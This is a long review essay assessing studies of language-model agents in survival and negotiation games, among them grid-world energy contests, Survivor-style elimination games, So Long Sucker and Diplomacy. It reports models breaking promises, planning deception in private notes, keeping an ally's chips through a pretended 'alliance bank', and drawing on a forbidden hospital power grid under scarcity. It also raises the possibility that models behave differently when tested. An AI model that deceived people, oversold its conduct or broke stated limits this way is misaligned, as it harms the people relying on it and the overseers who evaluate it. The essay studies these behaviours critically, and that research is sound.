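Nobody appears to have repeated the two-player energy trials with models from 2026. *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*, by Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues, is the closest follow-up. In it, GPT-4o mini plays a version of Sugarscape where attacking is dangerous because players can't see how much sugar their neighbours have. The fighter with more sugar almost always wins and takes everything, and the loser dies.

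Players attacked in about 1.2 percent of the cases where they had someone next to them. There were about 376,000 such cases in 135 runs, so players made an average of roughly 33 attacks per run. If Moroni and colleagues had reported the share of runs with at least one attack, as the energy-grid researchers apparently did with their trials, the same players would have looked extremely violent.

The prompt also told players that a greater difference between their genes, represented by a number, made them more aggressive towards each other. Genetic difference explained less than 0.1 percent of the variation in attacks, so telling a model that it is aggressive doesn't guarantee that it will act that way. Players attacked slightly more often when the odds favored fighting, at 1.41 percent compared with 1.03 percent otherwise.

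Moroni and colleagues take the low rate as confirmation that GPT-4o mini is not very aggressive, because the energy-grid researchers also reported no attacks by it. But the two studies may not have used the same model. The energy-grid paper gives the model's version date as April 16, 2025, the date of OpenAI's o4-mini.

Models seem to rarely harm others when doing so brings no reward. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026) had five small open models answer exam questions to earn energy, which they spent on every word they wrote. In one version, a player could spend 10 units to make a question worthless to everyone. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times, when the prompt told it to maximise its own energy. A selfish player had little reason to do it more often, because sabotage used energy and earned none.

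The stated goal had a much larger effect in that experiment. Players told to maximise their own energy never donated any in the main version. When players were told to maximise the group's total instead, Google's Gemma 4 model used 29 percent of its actions to donate, mainly to revive larger models that had run out of energy. Gemma 4 ran out of energy itself in two of five runs, although the prompt still described survival as the primary motivation. If the model had a strong and general survival instinct, changing the stated goal should not have overridden it so easily.

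Claude models sometimes attack other players in these games. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) put 16 Claude 3.5 Sonnet players on a small grid with limited food. They made between 19 and 85 attacks per game, even though each attack used up a token and the rules listed no loot for the attacker. Killing a rival did leave more food for everyone else.

The number of attacks fell as survival became harder, but mainly because players died sooner. Attacks made up about 12 or 13 percent of actions in the easiest games and 9 percent in the hardest. There were no attacks in a single game where players could also reproduce and talk, but that game also had a smaller grid and different rules. Pasichnyk ran most settings only once, so the trend is uncertain. Still, the dozens of attacks in one game show that a Claude model can attack under some rules, even though the Claude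 models in the energy grid never did.

Scarcity can also affect how models treat people outside the game. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025), four copies of a model had to survive 13 turns and could draw on a power grid that supplied hospitals and homes. The prompt described this as forbidden and a major ethical violation. Over 570 runs with 11 models, scarcity led nearly half of the models to use the grid substantially more.

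Some models used the grid heavily even when they already had enough power to survive, up to 36 times in a run that allowed at most 52 actions. Fear of running out can't easily explain that. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used the grid, even when at risk of dying. No model shared power to any meaningful extent, although sharing the legitimate supply fairly would have let all four players survive. Claude 3.5 Haiku did share in the energy grid, so its willingness to share also varied with the game.

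More recent results are mixed. *TerraLingua* (2026), which studies a long-running grid world where some players run on GPT-5.1, reports mostly cooperation, but also one escalating exchange of energy thefts. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), models chose which memes to post in order to stay in business. All ten picked harmful memes more often when the prompt stressed that their survival was at risk, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. The models apparently expected provocative content to earn more, so they may have picked harmful memes as the most likely way to survive.

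## Games of elimination by vote

In games modelled on the television show *Survivor*, players have to vote somebody out every round, whereas players in the war games and on the energy grids could usually choose to harm nobody. The *Survivor* games are more useful for studying betrayal because players make promises to each other in private before they vote.

### How Agent Island works

Murphy (2026), in *Agent Island*, ran 999 games with 49 models. Each game has seven players, all run on different models. The players know each other only by labels such as PXBB, so they can't see which model they are facing. Each of the first five rounds has the same steps:

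1. In random order, each player picks another player for a short private talk.
2. Each player makes a pitch to the whole group for staying in the game.
3. Each player privately votes to eliminate one of the others and gives a reason. The player with the most votes leaves, and the program breaks ties at random.
4. All the players, including those already voted out, update their notes on the game.

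Two players are then left. They make their final pitches, and the five eliminated players vote for the winner.

Nobody can abstain, so every game contains 25 votes to eliminate someone (7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3). These forced votes don't count as aggression.

Murphy gives each model a skill score, *s*, and assumes that a player's chance of winning is its share of the total skill in the game:

chance that player 1 wins = *s*₁ / (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₇)

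With only two players, a model with a skill score of 3 would beat one with a score of 1 in 3/(3 + 1) = 75 percent of games. Murphy's method finds the scores that best fit the record of who beat whom, so beating strong opponents counts for more than beating weak ones.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first with a score of 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 with 3.10 and GPT-5.3 Codex with 2.86. The formula gives GPT-5.5 about a 64 percent chance of beating GPT-5.2 one on one. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45 percent, while a player chosen at random would win 14 percent.

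A different prompt could considerably change a model's skill score. *Outwit, Outplay, Out-Generate*, an earlier *Survivor* simulation by Thudium, Cimini and colleagues, ran all the players on GPT-4. Three had a charismatic personality written into their prompts and three an aloof one. The charismatic players won 82 percent of 17 games. If the personalities made no difference, they would do at least that well less than 1 percent of the time.

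### Why models favour finalists from their own company

Murphy also found that eliminated players favoured finalists made by their own company. In games where the two finalists came from different companies, this preference averaged 8.3 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.7 to 11.8.

| Finalist's company | Extra support from the same company's models (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
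|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15.7 | 10.2 to 21.3 |
| Google | 10.4 | −3.0 to 23.7 |
| xAI | 7.5 | −2.1 to 17.1 |
| Anthropic | 3.7 | −1.7 to 9.1 |

Only OpenAI's figure is statistically significant by itself. The intervals for OpenAI and Anthropic don't overlap, so those two companies' models probably differ. There is too little evidence to say much about Google's or xAI's models.

These figures may be slightly too high. Murphy compares voters from a finalist's company with all other voters, including those from the rival finalist's company. If the rival's voters also favour their own finalist, they widen the gap.

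Favouritism doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 won so often. GPT-5.2 would have benefited from it too, and voters from other companies also chose OpenAI finalists about 61 percent of the time.

The labels hide each player's model but not its writing style. Models from one company probably share much of their training, so they may argue in similar ways and find each other's arguments persuasive. A voter in Agent Island could therefore favour a familiar style without recognising its source. Researchers have found a related bias when models grade text. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) lists this bias among its reasons for scoring games by the rules instead of asking a model to judge.

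Voters may also be rewarding allies from earlier in the game, since models that reason alike may form alliances more easily and vote for the same targets. The finalists' strength could also skew the results, because Murphy adjusts for each company's average popularity but not for the individual model's. An OpenAI finalist that has outlasted another OpenAI model may be unusually strong, and voters from every company might prefer it.

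Comparing voters within the same game would deal with this last problem, since they all judge the same two finalists. To test the effect of style, a researcher could have a separate model rewrite every message in neutral prose before the players read it. If the preference disappeared, style would be the likely cause.

### Counting broken promises

The ranking doesn't show which models broke agreements. A model that kept every promise would get the same score as one that broke them all if both won equally often against the same opponents.

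Murphy has published the game logs, which include the private talks, the votes and the reasons for them, so a researcher could count betrayals directly. The researcher would record who made each promise, to whom, on what conditions and for which rounds, then check the promises against the votes.

A sample game shows how much judgement it takes to identify a betrayal. With five players left, QSZX wrote that it and PXBB had agreed not to vote for each other that round. PXBB voted for QSZX anyway, QSZX was eliminated, and PXBB later won the game. This looks like betrayal, but the evidence for the agreement is QSZX's own account, and a researcher would need to find where PXBB agreed in their private talk to confirm it.

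Another player, XTFR, had agreed not to vote against either PXBB or ZJLW, with exceptions for "evasion/contradiction/chaos" that were vague enough to excuse almost any vote. By the fifth round, PXBB and ZJLW were the only opponents left, so XTFR had to vote against one of them and chose ZJLW. If both agreements still applied, the rules forced XTFR to break one, although XTFR had chosen to make both. It would be best to count forced breaches separately from avoidable ones.

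Promises can also be kept by chance, and how often depends on the promise and the number of players left.

| Players left | Random voter spares a given ally | Random voter picks an agreed target |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 83% | 17% |
| 5 | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |

With five players left, a model that spared its allies 80 percent of the time would therefore be doing barely better than chance.

Nobody seems to have published a count of broken promises for Agent Island. The closest work is by He and colleagues, who had ten mostly small models play 22 games, including a version of *Survivor* with a jury. One of their measures is how often a model that calls for a player to be voted out then votes that way itself. But calling for a vote against one player is not a promise to spare another, so a model that then votes differently has been inconsistent without necessarily betraying anyone.

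### The Elimination Game

Lech Mazur's *Elimination Game Benchmark* includes a measure of betrayal. Eight models play in each game under the labels P1 to P8. In each round, every player makes one public statement of up to 80 words and ranks the others as partners for private talks. Players then exchange private messages in three stages, with limits of 70, 50 and 30 words, before voting secretly to eliminate someone. A tie leads to short statements and another vote. If the tie remains, the tied player with more votes over the whole game leaves, or one is chosen at random if those totals are also equal. When two players are left, the eliminated players choose the winner.

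Mazur ranks models by finishing position, so coming second is worth more than coming seventh. In Agent Island's ranking, both count equally as losses.

In early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Preview ranked first with a rating of 6.68, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning was second with 6.66. The uncertainty in each rating was almost 0.3, so the two were effectively tied. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was third with 6.32. These standings cover models that are now out of date, and SourcePulse's *elimination_game* page shows that Mazur was still updating the benchmark in January 2026.

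Mazur measures how often each model betrays a partner it has talked with privately, and how often its partners betray it. In April 2025, Hacker News commenters discussing the charts noted that Claude models betrayed partners most often and that partners seldom betrayed them. GPT-4.5 led the ranking but was near the bottom for betrayal, so a model could evidently do well without betraying many partners.

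However, players can talk in private without promising to spare each other. In one private message, Gemini 2.0 Flash told another player that it had been caught and that Gemini would vote against it. A vote that followed would be hostile but would break no promise. If the measure counts every vote against a recent partner, it will overstate betrayal. It would also miss a player who broke an agreement to vote with a partner by voting against a third player.

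Models that survive longer may also get higher betrayal rates without being any less loyal. With three players left, each has only two possible targets and has probably talked to at least one of them. A fair comparison would use rounds with the same number of players. Mazur also ran a version with only public statements, and votes from those games could show how often players turn on each other when they cannot make private promises.

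### When private and public messages conflict

The logs contain clear examples of players planning to mislead others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet told an ally, "Our alliance stays strong privately, but we'll appear distant publicly." The purpose was to win over P6, who did not know about the plan. *A Game of Bots*, a blog post about the benchmark, quotes this message and another in which GPT-4o suggested asking one player casual questions to get information about another.

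DeepSeek R1 went further in a message quoted by Mazur, proposing to "keep P6 trusting until we pivot". Pretending not to have an ally deceives the other players, but it betrays them only if they were promised support. If DeepSeek and its ally had promised to protect P6, carrying out this plan would be betrayal.

These examples can't show how common such plans are. For the blog, a language model picked the three "scariest" of 100 random messages, while Mazur chose quotations for their entertainment value.

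Competition may not be the main reason for misleading messages either. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues ran a resource-gathering simulation with GPT-5.4 players whose prompts never mentioned deception or strategy. They classed 28.7 percent of messages as deceptive when the players' goals were fully aligned and 21.7 percent when the players competed. Players with the same goals have little reason to trick each other, so some of the messages counted as deceptive may be milder than lying for advantage. A study of elimination games should therefore include a cooperative version, to measure how many misleading messages players send when nobody gains from them.

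### One winner and a jury

Only one player can win an elimination game, so every alliance has to end. Former allies in the economists' laboratory contests could split the prize, and most did when the shares were equal. Allies in an elimination game can't split the win, so they can keep a promise to reach the last two together but not a promise that both will win. The game So Long Sucker, which rewards betraying an ally, creates the same pressure without a jury.

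The jury makes betrayal riskier, because the players you betray may later vote on whether you win. Suppose three players are left in Agent Island and your vote decides whether your ally or an outsider is eliminated. If each of the five jurors is equally likely to choose either finalist, you have a 50 percent chance of winning. If you vote out your ally and they are certain to vote against you, you need three of the other four votes, and your chance falls to 31 percent.

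Betrayal can still be the better choice if your ally is popular. Suppose each juror has a 40 percent chance of choosing you over your ally and a 60 percent chance of choosing you over the outsider. Keeping your ally gives you a 32 percent chance of winning. Voting them out raises it to 48 percent, even though you lose their vote. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave this reason for leaving its closest ally, whom it called "too strategically strong to face in the final rounds."

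Secret voting weakens the jury's threat early in the game, because a player who loses to several votes may not know who cast them. Votes are harder to hide at the last elimination, because a player who receives two of the three votes can tell that both opponents cast them.

The threat also depends on how jurors choose. They can no longer win, so a purely selfish juror has no reason to punish anyone. Finalists seem to expect jurors to care about loyalty, and in its closing statements DeepSeek R1 accused rivals of abandoning allies for personal gain. But XTFR presented its vote against ZJLW to the Agent Island jury as proof that it put rules before loyalty. Betrayal might help a finalist if the jury admired independence.

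We could measure the jury's effect from the logs by comparing the votes of jurors whom a finalist had betrayed with those of other jurors in the same game. A more direct test would be to run two versions of the game, one where a jury chooses between the last two players and one where a coin toss does. If betrayals were more common without the jury, the threat of punishment would explain some of the loyalty in the original game.

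Even an accurate count would only describe conduct in a game that allows betrayal. In the funding proposal for *Agent Island*, Murphy acknowledges that models may hold back from manipulation they are capable of, and may behave differently if they recognise they are being tested. Murphy also notes that the models receive no explicit reward for winning, so they may behave differently when more is at stake.

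### Comparing models with human contestants

No sound human baseline seems to exist for these games. Murphy cites a 2017 article on *Survivor* by the economist Dean Karlan, but the article uses the show to teach economic principles and gives no betrayal rate to compare with the models'. He et al. also leave comparisons with human players for later work.

Television would be an imperfect source even if someone coded every promise. Producers choose the contestants and edit the footage, so viewers may see the dramatic betrayals and miss many kept promises. Contestants also compete for a large cash prize and must live with their reputation afterwards. A better baseline would come from paid participants playing Agent Island by text, with the same labels, message limits and secret votes as the models. Researchers could then count promises and breaches in both groups by the same rules.

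## So Long Sucker, a game that rewards betraying an ally

*So Long Sucker* is a four-player board game that the game theorists Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik invented in 1950. Like the elimination games, it ends with a single winner. It has no votes or jury, so a player who wins by betraying an ally never faces that ally's judgement.

### How the game works

Each player starts with seven chips of their own colour. On a turn, a player puts one chip on the table, either to start a new pile or on top of an existing one. What happens next depends on the colours in that pile:

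- If the chip matches the one directly beneath it, the player who owns that colour captures the pile, even if somebody else placed the chip. That player removes at least one of the captured chips from the game, keeps the rest and moves next.
- If there is no capture, the player who just moved chooses who goes next, but can't choose anyone whose colour is in the pile.
- If every remaining player's colour is in the pile, the turn goes to the player whose highest chip lies deepest.

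Captured chips of another player's colour are called *prisoners*. Their holder can play them, discard them or give them away. A player who receives the turn with no chips to play is eliminated unless somebody donates a prisoner. After an elimination, the turn goes back to whoever passed it. The last player left wins, even with no chips in hand. Players can make any deal as long as they make it openly, but the rules don't enforce it.

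*So Long Sucker* (De Carufel and Jerade, 2024) studies a later version in which players score more points the longer they last. Second place then earns points, so players have less reason to risk everything on winning.

### An alliance and its end

Here is a position based on an example from De Carufel and Jerade. Green is already out, and it is Yellow's turn.

| Place | Chips |
|---|---|
| Pile 1, from bottom to top | blue, yellow, red |
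| Pile 2 | blue |
| Red's hand | three red |
| Blue's hand | two blue |
| Yellow's hand | one blue |

Red could capture pile 1 with a red chip, but must get the turn before Blue covers it. Yellow is about to run out of chips, and the only yellow chip is in pile 1. So Red offers Yellow a deal. Yellow will start a new pile with the blue chip and pass the turn to Red. Red will then capture pile 1 and give Yellow the yellow chip.

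Yellow could put the blue chip on pile 2 instead, which would give Blue a capture and the next turn. But Blue has no prisoner to offer in return, so Yellow accepts Red's deal.

Red captures pile 1, then breaks the deal by discarding both the yellow chip and the blue one. Red now has four red chips, starts a new pile with one of them and passes the turn to Yellow. Yellow has nothing to play and is out. Blue can't help, because players can give away only prisoners and Blue has none.

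It is Red's turn again, with three red chips against Blue's two blue ones. De Carufel and Jerade proved that on a simple board like this one, with two players and two colours left, the player to move can force a win exactly when they hold more chips of their own colour than the opponent holds of theirs. Red can therefore force a win. If Red had kept the promise, Red would have had the same four chips but two opponents.

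### Whether winning requires betrayal

The software engineer Luis Fernando Yupanqui, who ran the game with language models, writes in *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026) that "betrayal is mathematically required to win". This is true only in the sense that two allies can't both win. Turning on an ally is betrayal only if it breaks a promise, and a player can avoid that by promising less. For example, Red could have promised only to return the yellow chip, returned it, and then tried to eliminate Yellow.

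The endgame analysis supports this distinction for that stage of the game. The winning player captures every pile with their own colour on top, then covers the opponent's tallest pile, or starts a new pile if there is none to cover. This method involves no deals or donations, so it requires no trust or deception.

But the proof applies only after two players are out, so it can't show that a player could get that far without breaking a promise. De Carufel and Jerade argue that players need deals earlier in the game, because a player often can't be sure of a capture without help. Nobody has proved that players also need to break those deals.

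So Long Sucker can even be played without deals. Sharan and Adak (2024), in *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'*, removed negotiation and trained simple programs on the remaining rules. Someone still wins each completed game without promising anything. The programs' reward depended mainly on making legal moves quickly, so their results don't show how well a silent player would do against players who can bargain.

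A reader replying to Yupanqui's forum post, *So Long Sucker*, argues that players could openly offer deals that include a stated chance of betrayal. Skilled players might learn that lying early doesn't help them and that nobody should believe promises near the end. The rules explain why allies eventually turn on each other, but not why a particular player lies about it.

### Why Gemini won more of the longer games

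Yupanqui had four models play 146 games in January 2026. The models were Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, all well behind today's best models. Players started with three, five or seven chips each, and games lasted about 17 to 55 turns.

Gemini won 9 percent of games with three chips, 40 percent with five and 70 percent with seven. GPT-OSS's win rate fell from 67 percent to 20 percent over the same range. Yupanqui concludes that Gemini's manipulation had more time to work in longer games, and that short tests underestimate how well models can deceive.

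However, the 9 and 70 percent figures both come from games in which the models could not talk. Apart Research's *Deception Scales*, a summary of the same experiment, gives separate results for silent and talking games.

| Share of games won | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Kimi K2 | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three chips, silent | 9.3% | 67.4% | 4.7% | 18.6% |
| Three chips, talking | 34.9% | 32.6% | 16.3% | 16.3% |
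| Seven chips, silent | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Seven chips, talking | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini's win rate rose by 61 percentage points from short to long silent games, and by 55 from short to long talking games. Lies told in conversation can't explain the rise in silent games and aren't needed to explain the similar rise in talking games. A more likely reason is that longer games reward players who keep track of the board and plan ahead. Some early accounts of the experiment report a rise from 9 to 90 percent, but they compare short silent games with long talking ones, which combines the effects of game length and conversation.

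The percentages are consistent with 43 three-chip games and 10 seven-chip games in each mode. Even with so few long games, Gemini's improvement in silent play is unlikely to be luck. It won 4 of 43 short games and 7 of 10 long ones, and chance alone would produce a jump at least that large only about once in 5,000 experiments. Gemini won 9 of 10 long games when players could talk, but the difference between 7 and 9 wins is far too small to show that talking helped.

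Talking did seem to matter in short games, where Gemini won 15 times out of 43 with talking and 4 without it. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 1 percent of the time. Gemini may have gained by deceiving the other players or by making useful deals and keeping them. To find out which, a researcher would need to count the promises Gemini made and broke.

### The alliance bank

Gemini's best-known tactic in the talking games was the "alliance bank". It offered to hold another player's chips "for safekeeping" and promised to return them "once the board is clean". Later, it announced that the bank was closed and kept the chips.

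If a player handed over chips because Gemini promised to return them, and Gemini then kept them to win, Gemini betrayed that player. That is true whatever the arrangement was called, and even if, as Yupanqui writes, Gemini never technically lied. The rules of the game gave Gemini a reason to take the chips, but Gemini made up the pretence of a bank itself.

It is unclear how often this happened. Yupanqui counted 23 mentions of the phrase "alliance bank", but a single scheme could produce several mentions, and an offer that everyone refused would also count.

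The 237 "gaslighting phrases" attributed to Gemini are even harder to interpret. They consist of 89 uses of "look at the board", 67 of "obviously", 45 of "as promised" and 36 of "you're hallucinating". A player who had just kept a promise might also write "as promised". "You're hallucinating" might have been accurate, since Yupanqui acknowledged in a reply to *So Long Sucker* that Kimi had trouble keeping track of the game. In one of the quoted messages about the bank, Gemini wrote that Yellow kept describing captures that had never happened. Without the board position, we can't tell which player was right.

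### When private notes contradict public messages

The models had an optional tool for writing notes that the other players couldn't see. Yupanqui found 107 cases in which a private note contradicted a public message. In one, Gemini wrote a plan to "ally with Blue to eliminate Yellow, then betray Blue", while telling Yellow that they could both win by working together. The message was false because only one player can win, and the note suggests that Gemini meant to mislead Yellow.

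This example is convincing, but the total is less reliable.

| Model | Private notes | Reported contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89 | 41 |
| Kimi K2 | 307 | 38 |
| Qwen3 32B | 116 | 19 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0 | 9 |

GPT-OSS never wrote a private note, so the nine cases in which it supposedly contradicted one must be errors or reflect a different definition. The same problem could affect the other models' counts.

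Yupanqui uses GPT-OSS's lack of notes to argue that it was "bullshitting" rather than lying. In the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction, a liar knows the truth and hides it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what is true. But not using an optional tool is weak evidence that a model wasn't keeping track of the truth. GPT-OSS may have worked out its moves in the hidden reasoning it can produce before replying.

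The note-taking tool may also have encouraged scheming. Shi and colleagues note that earlier studies of games found private plans to deceive almost everywhere, and question whether this comes from the models or from how researchers run the tests. The game's reputation could have a similar effect. In a later game against a person, Kimi wrote privately that "typically in this game, players form temporary alliances", which suggests it was drawing on training text about *So Long Sucker*. Testing the same rules under an unfamiliar name would help show how much of the plotting comes from that reputation.

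### Gemini against copies of itself

Yupanqui also ran 16 games in which all four players were copies of Gemini 3 Flash. None of the copies mentioned an alliance bank. They talked about a fair "rotation" of turns 377 times, compared with 12 times in the mixed games. Each copy won about a quarter of the games.

Yupanqui argues that Gemini cooperates when it expects others to and exploits players it recognises as weak. If so, a model could behave well when capable evaluators test it and then manipulate less capable users.

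The equal wins don't support this explanation, because four copies of the same model should each win about a quarter of the time whether they all cooperate, all cheat or all move at random, as long as no seat has an advantage. The cooperation also had limits, since three of the four copies had to be eliminated before one could win.

The missing alliance bank is better evidence that Gemini's behaviour changed, because any of the four players in each game might have proposed one. But the weakness of its opponents is only one possible reason for the change. Copies of the same model tend to respond to a situation in similar ways, so a proposal to take turns would probably appeal to all of them. A bank works only if someone is willing to hand over their chips, and Gemini might propose one just as readily to strong players from another company if they seemed willing to do so.

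The copies may also have picked up each other's tone. A language model tends to continue in the style of the text it is given, so one friendly message about rotation can lead to many more. The 377 mentions average about 24 per game, and many may repeat a plan the players had already agreed on.

The later games against people partly test whether Gemini saved its manipulative phrases for weak opponents. If it did, it should have used few of them in these games, which a person usually won. Yet it produced 544 of the 1,245 phrases that Yupanqui flagged in them, although some were probably aimed at the other models. Gemini mentioned the alliance bank much less often, and the phrase came up only seven times in 607 games, perhaps because people were less willing to hand over their chips.

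The obvious next experiment would seat Gemini with three different models that play as well as it does. If it cooperated with them too, Yupanqui's explanation would look stronger. Another experiment could keep the weak opponents but rewrite their messages in the friendly tone of Gemini's copies. If the alliance bank then disappeared, tone would explain Gemini's behavior better than the opponents' weakness does.

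### People against the models

Between January 19 and February 19, 2026, visitors to Yupanqui's website could play against three models at once. People won 535 of the 605 completed games, or 88.4 percent, compared with the 25 percent expected if all four players were equally good. They were eliminated first in only 3.5 percent of completed games.

Yupanqui interprets this as a failure of the models' deception, but the win rate also depends on other skills, such as keeping track of the chips. A model that can't follow the state of the game could lose even to people who believe all its lies. One reader who tried the game reported that Kimi kept getting the chips wrong and described eliminations that had not happened.

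Gemini's win rate fell from 70 percent against models to 3.7 percent against people, partly because the people won so often. They won 88.4 percent of the games, which left 11.6 percent for the three models at each table, an average of about 3.9 percent each. Gemini was therefore about average for a model in these games.

The choice of opponents made some games easier but doesn't explain the overall result. More than a third of the completed games were against three copies of Kimi, and people won 92.8 percent of those. The most useful comparison comes from 226 games in which a person played Gemini, GPT-OSS and Kimi, effectively taking Qwen's place from the first experiment. People won 87.6 percent of these games, while Qwen won at most 19 percent against the same three models at any game length.

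Yupanqui also argues that mixed teams of models are the hardest to beat, because people won only 60 percent of games against one such team, but that team played just five games. In the matchups with published results, people won about 86 percent of games against mixed teams and 91 percent against three copies of one model. Chance or the many games against Kimi could explain that gap.

#### The games people did not finish

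Most visitors never finished a game. Of 5,746 recorded sessions, 3,505 reached the first turn, 1,117 reached turn 20, and 605 ended with a winner. If people tended to leave when they were losing, the 88.4 percent figure would be too high.

Yupanqui rejects this possibility because the person had already been eliminated in only 20 of the 2,900 games that people abandoned. But nobody had been eliminated yet in 2,845 of those games, and a player can be losing badly long before running out of chips. The position of the chips when each person left would be more informative.

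Even so, selective quitting probably can't explain the whole result. If everyone who quit after reaching turn 20 would have lost, people would still have won about 48 percent of the games that got that far, nearly twice the rate expected by chance. This estimate assumes that every completed game reached turn 20. The win rate also stayed between 86.5 and 91.2 percent across games of different lengths. The safest conclusion is that people who understood the game well enough to continue usually beat these models.

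The totals in Yupanqui's account don't agree. The headline figure is 698 games, but 146 games between models and 605 with people make 751, and adding the 16 games between copies of Gemini makes 767. The account also gives both 605 and 607 as the number of completed games with people, and both 6,047 and 5,746 as the number of sessions. Two more games would hardly change the human win rate, but anyone using the data should first check which games each figure covers.

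These games could also provide a human baseline, which most research on betrayal by models lacks. People sent 8,231 messages in the same games, so a researcher could compare how often people and models broke their promises. Yupanqui hasn't published such a comparison.

### Whether the models mostly attacked each other

Yupanqui attributes the human victories mainly to fighting among the models. When a model captured a pile and removed a chip, it targeted another model 86 percent of the time and the person 14 percent of the time.

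Each model starts the game with two rival models and one human opponent. If it chose among them at random, it would target a model 67 percent of the time, so random choice would account for most of the 86 percent. The expected share falls to 50 percent once one rival model is out, and rises to 100 percent if the human goes out first. A model was almost always the first player out, so the expected share over a whole game is probably somewhat below 67 percent.

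The remaining gap of about 20 points or more could reflect which chips were available rather than a preference for attacking other models, because a player can remove only chips in the captured pile. If 58 percent of the piles contained none of the person's chips, and models removed one of the person's chips from a third of the rest, the overall figure would be 86 percent. A fair test would compare each choice with the chips available in that pile.

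The claim that Qwen did best against people because they ignored it has a similar problem. Qwen won 9.4 percent of its games against people, who aimed only 3.9 percent of their removals at it and 51.1 percent at Kimi. But in the matchups with published results, Qwen filled about 6 percent of the models' seats and Kimi about 55 percent, so people targeted each model roughly in proportion to how often they played against it.

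If the 86 percent figure reflects a real preference among the models for attacking each other, that preference was a poor strategy, because the human was usually the strongest player. To show that it caused the human victories, Yupanqui would need to check whether humans won more often in games where the models attacked each other more.

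## Broken promises in Diplomacy and in repeated games

In the board game *Diplomacy*, players make promises before almost every move, but the rules don't require them to keep any. Seven players lead the European powers of 1901: England, France, Germany, Italy, Austria, Russia and the Ottoman Empire. Each season they talk, mostly in private pairs, and then write orders for their armies and fleets, with all orders taking effect at once. A player wins by controlling 18 supply centres, the provinces that let a power maintain its units.

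The game has no dice. Every unit is equally strong and ties go to the defender, so a single army can't dislodge another. A second unit can *support* the attack, which makes it two against one, but that unit often belongs to another player. For example, an English army in Belgium can take Ruhr from a lone German army if a French army in Burgundy supports it. If France promises support and then orders something else, the attack fails, and England finds out only after the orders take effect.

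Only one player can win the elimination games and So Long Sucker, but Diplomacy players can also share a victory, which carries less prestige. An alliance in Diplomacy can therefore last to the end.

### How often human allies turn on each other

Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, studied 249 games from two online platforms, with about 145,000 messages. They identified friendships from players' orders rather than their words, counting two players as friends if they repeatedly supported each other's units. A betrayal was a hostile act by one player that ended an established friendship, such as invading the other's territory or supporting an enemy's attack.

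A friendship that had lasted two seasons had a 35 percent chance of ending, compared with 23 percent for one that had lasted ten or more. Friends were about five times as likely to become enemies as enemies were to become friends.

The victims did not expect the betrayals, and the messages contained only faint clues. Eventual betrayers wrote more cheerfully than their victims and talked less about future plans. A program that used such clues to distinguish friendships that would end in betrayal from those that would last was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for guessing.

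These figures give a useful human baseline for broken friendships, but not for broken promises. They count an attack on a friend as betrayal even if the attacker had promised nothing, and they leave out players who withheld promised support without attacking. In 2020, Denis Peskov and colleagues came closer to measuring broken promises by having Diplomacy players mark each message as true or false when they sent it. The players marked only a small share as lies.

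### Cicero

Meta's Cicero (2022) was the first program to play the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation, at a human level. It combined a fairly small language model with a planning program. Meta trained it to write messages that matched its planned moves, and described it as largely honest. Critics pointed to games in which Cicero broke its commitments, including one where it appeared to have set up the betrayal in advance. The dispute is partly about timing, because Cicero could revise its plan after sending a message, so a message could be accurate when sent but misleading by the time players moved. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis that credits Cicero's success mainly to its strategy rather than its communication.

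### General-purpose models play Diplomacy

Cicero needed extensive training on human games, but Duffy and colleagues built a program that lets language models play without special training. The program describes the board in text and lists the legal moves. In their main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model from Mistral. Players had three rounds of negotiation before each move, and games ended by the game year 1925.

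The score combined years survived, supply centres held and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, roughly what France would get for surviving to 1925 with 16 centres. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 scored 40.6 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 39.5, too close to o3's score to rank the three with confidence. Google's Gemma 3 12B scored lowest, with 29.4. All these models are now well behind the best available.

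o3 stayed on good terms with other players even when it had a large army. Duffy and colleagues suspected that these friendships held it back, so they ran games without any talking. o3 then beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points, compared with 0.65 when players could talk. The idea is plausible, but the published significance levels imply that the difference between those two gaps is smaller than its own standard error, so it could easily be chance.

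#### How the researchers counted broken promises

Duffy and colleagues counted promises by giving France's messages to GPT-4o, which picked out the promises and sorted them into four types. A second copy of GPT-4o then read France's next orders and judged whether France had kept each promise. They did this for eight games with each of four models.

| Share of promises broken | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral Small | Kimi K2 |
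|---|---|---|---|---|
| To stay out of a conflict | 10.4% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 29.9% |
| Not to attack, or to protect | 18.9% | 34.1% | 28.7% | 49.3% |
| To join an attack | 59.8% | 62.3% | 78.1% | 61.6% |
| To support another player | 65.8% | 74.4% | 76.0% | 71.8% |

On average, Gemini broke 35.2 percent of its promises and Kimi 51.2 percent. Little of this gap comes from the kinds of promises they made. Kimi promised joint attacks about twice as often as Gemini did, and models often broke such promises, but with Gemini's mix of promises Kimi would still have broken about 48 percent.

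All four models broke most of their promises to help with an attack and kept most of their promises to leave others alone. Duffy and colleagues suggest that models understand which promises would limit their freedom. A simpler explanation is that helping with an attack takes skill, while a player can leave others alone by ordering units to stay put, which many of the models did more than half the time.
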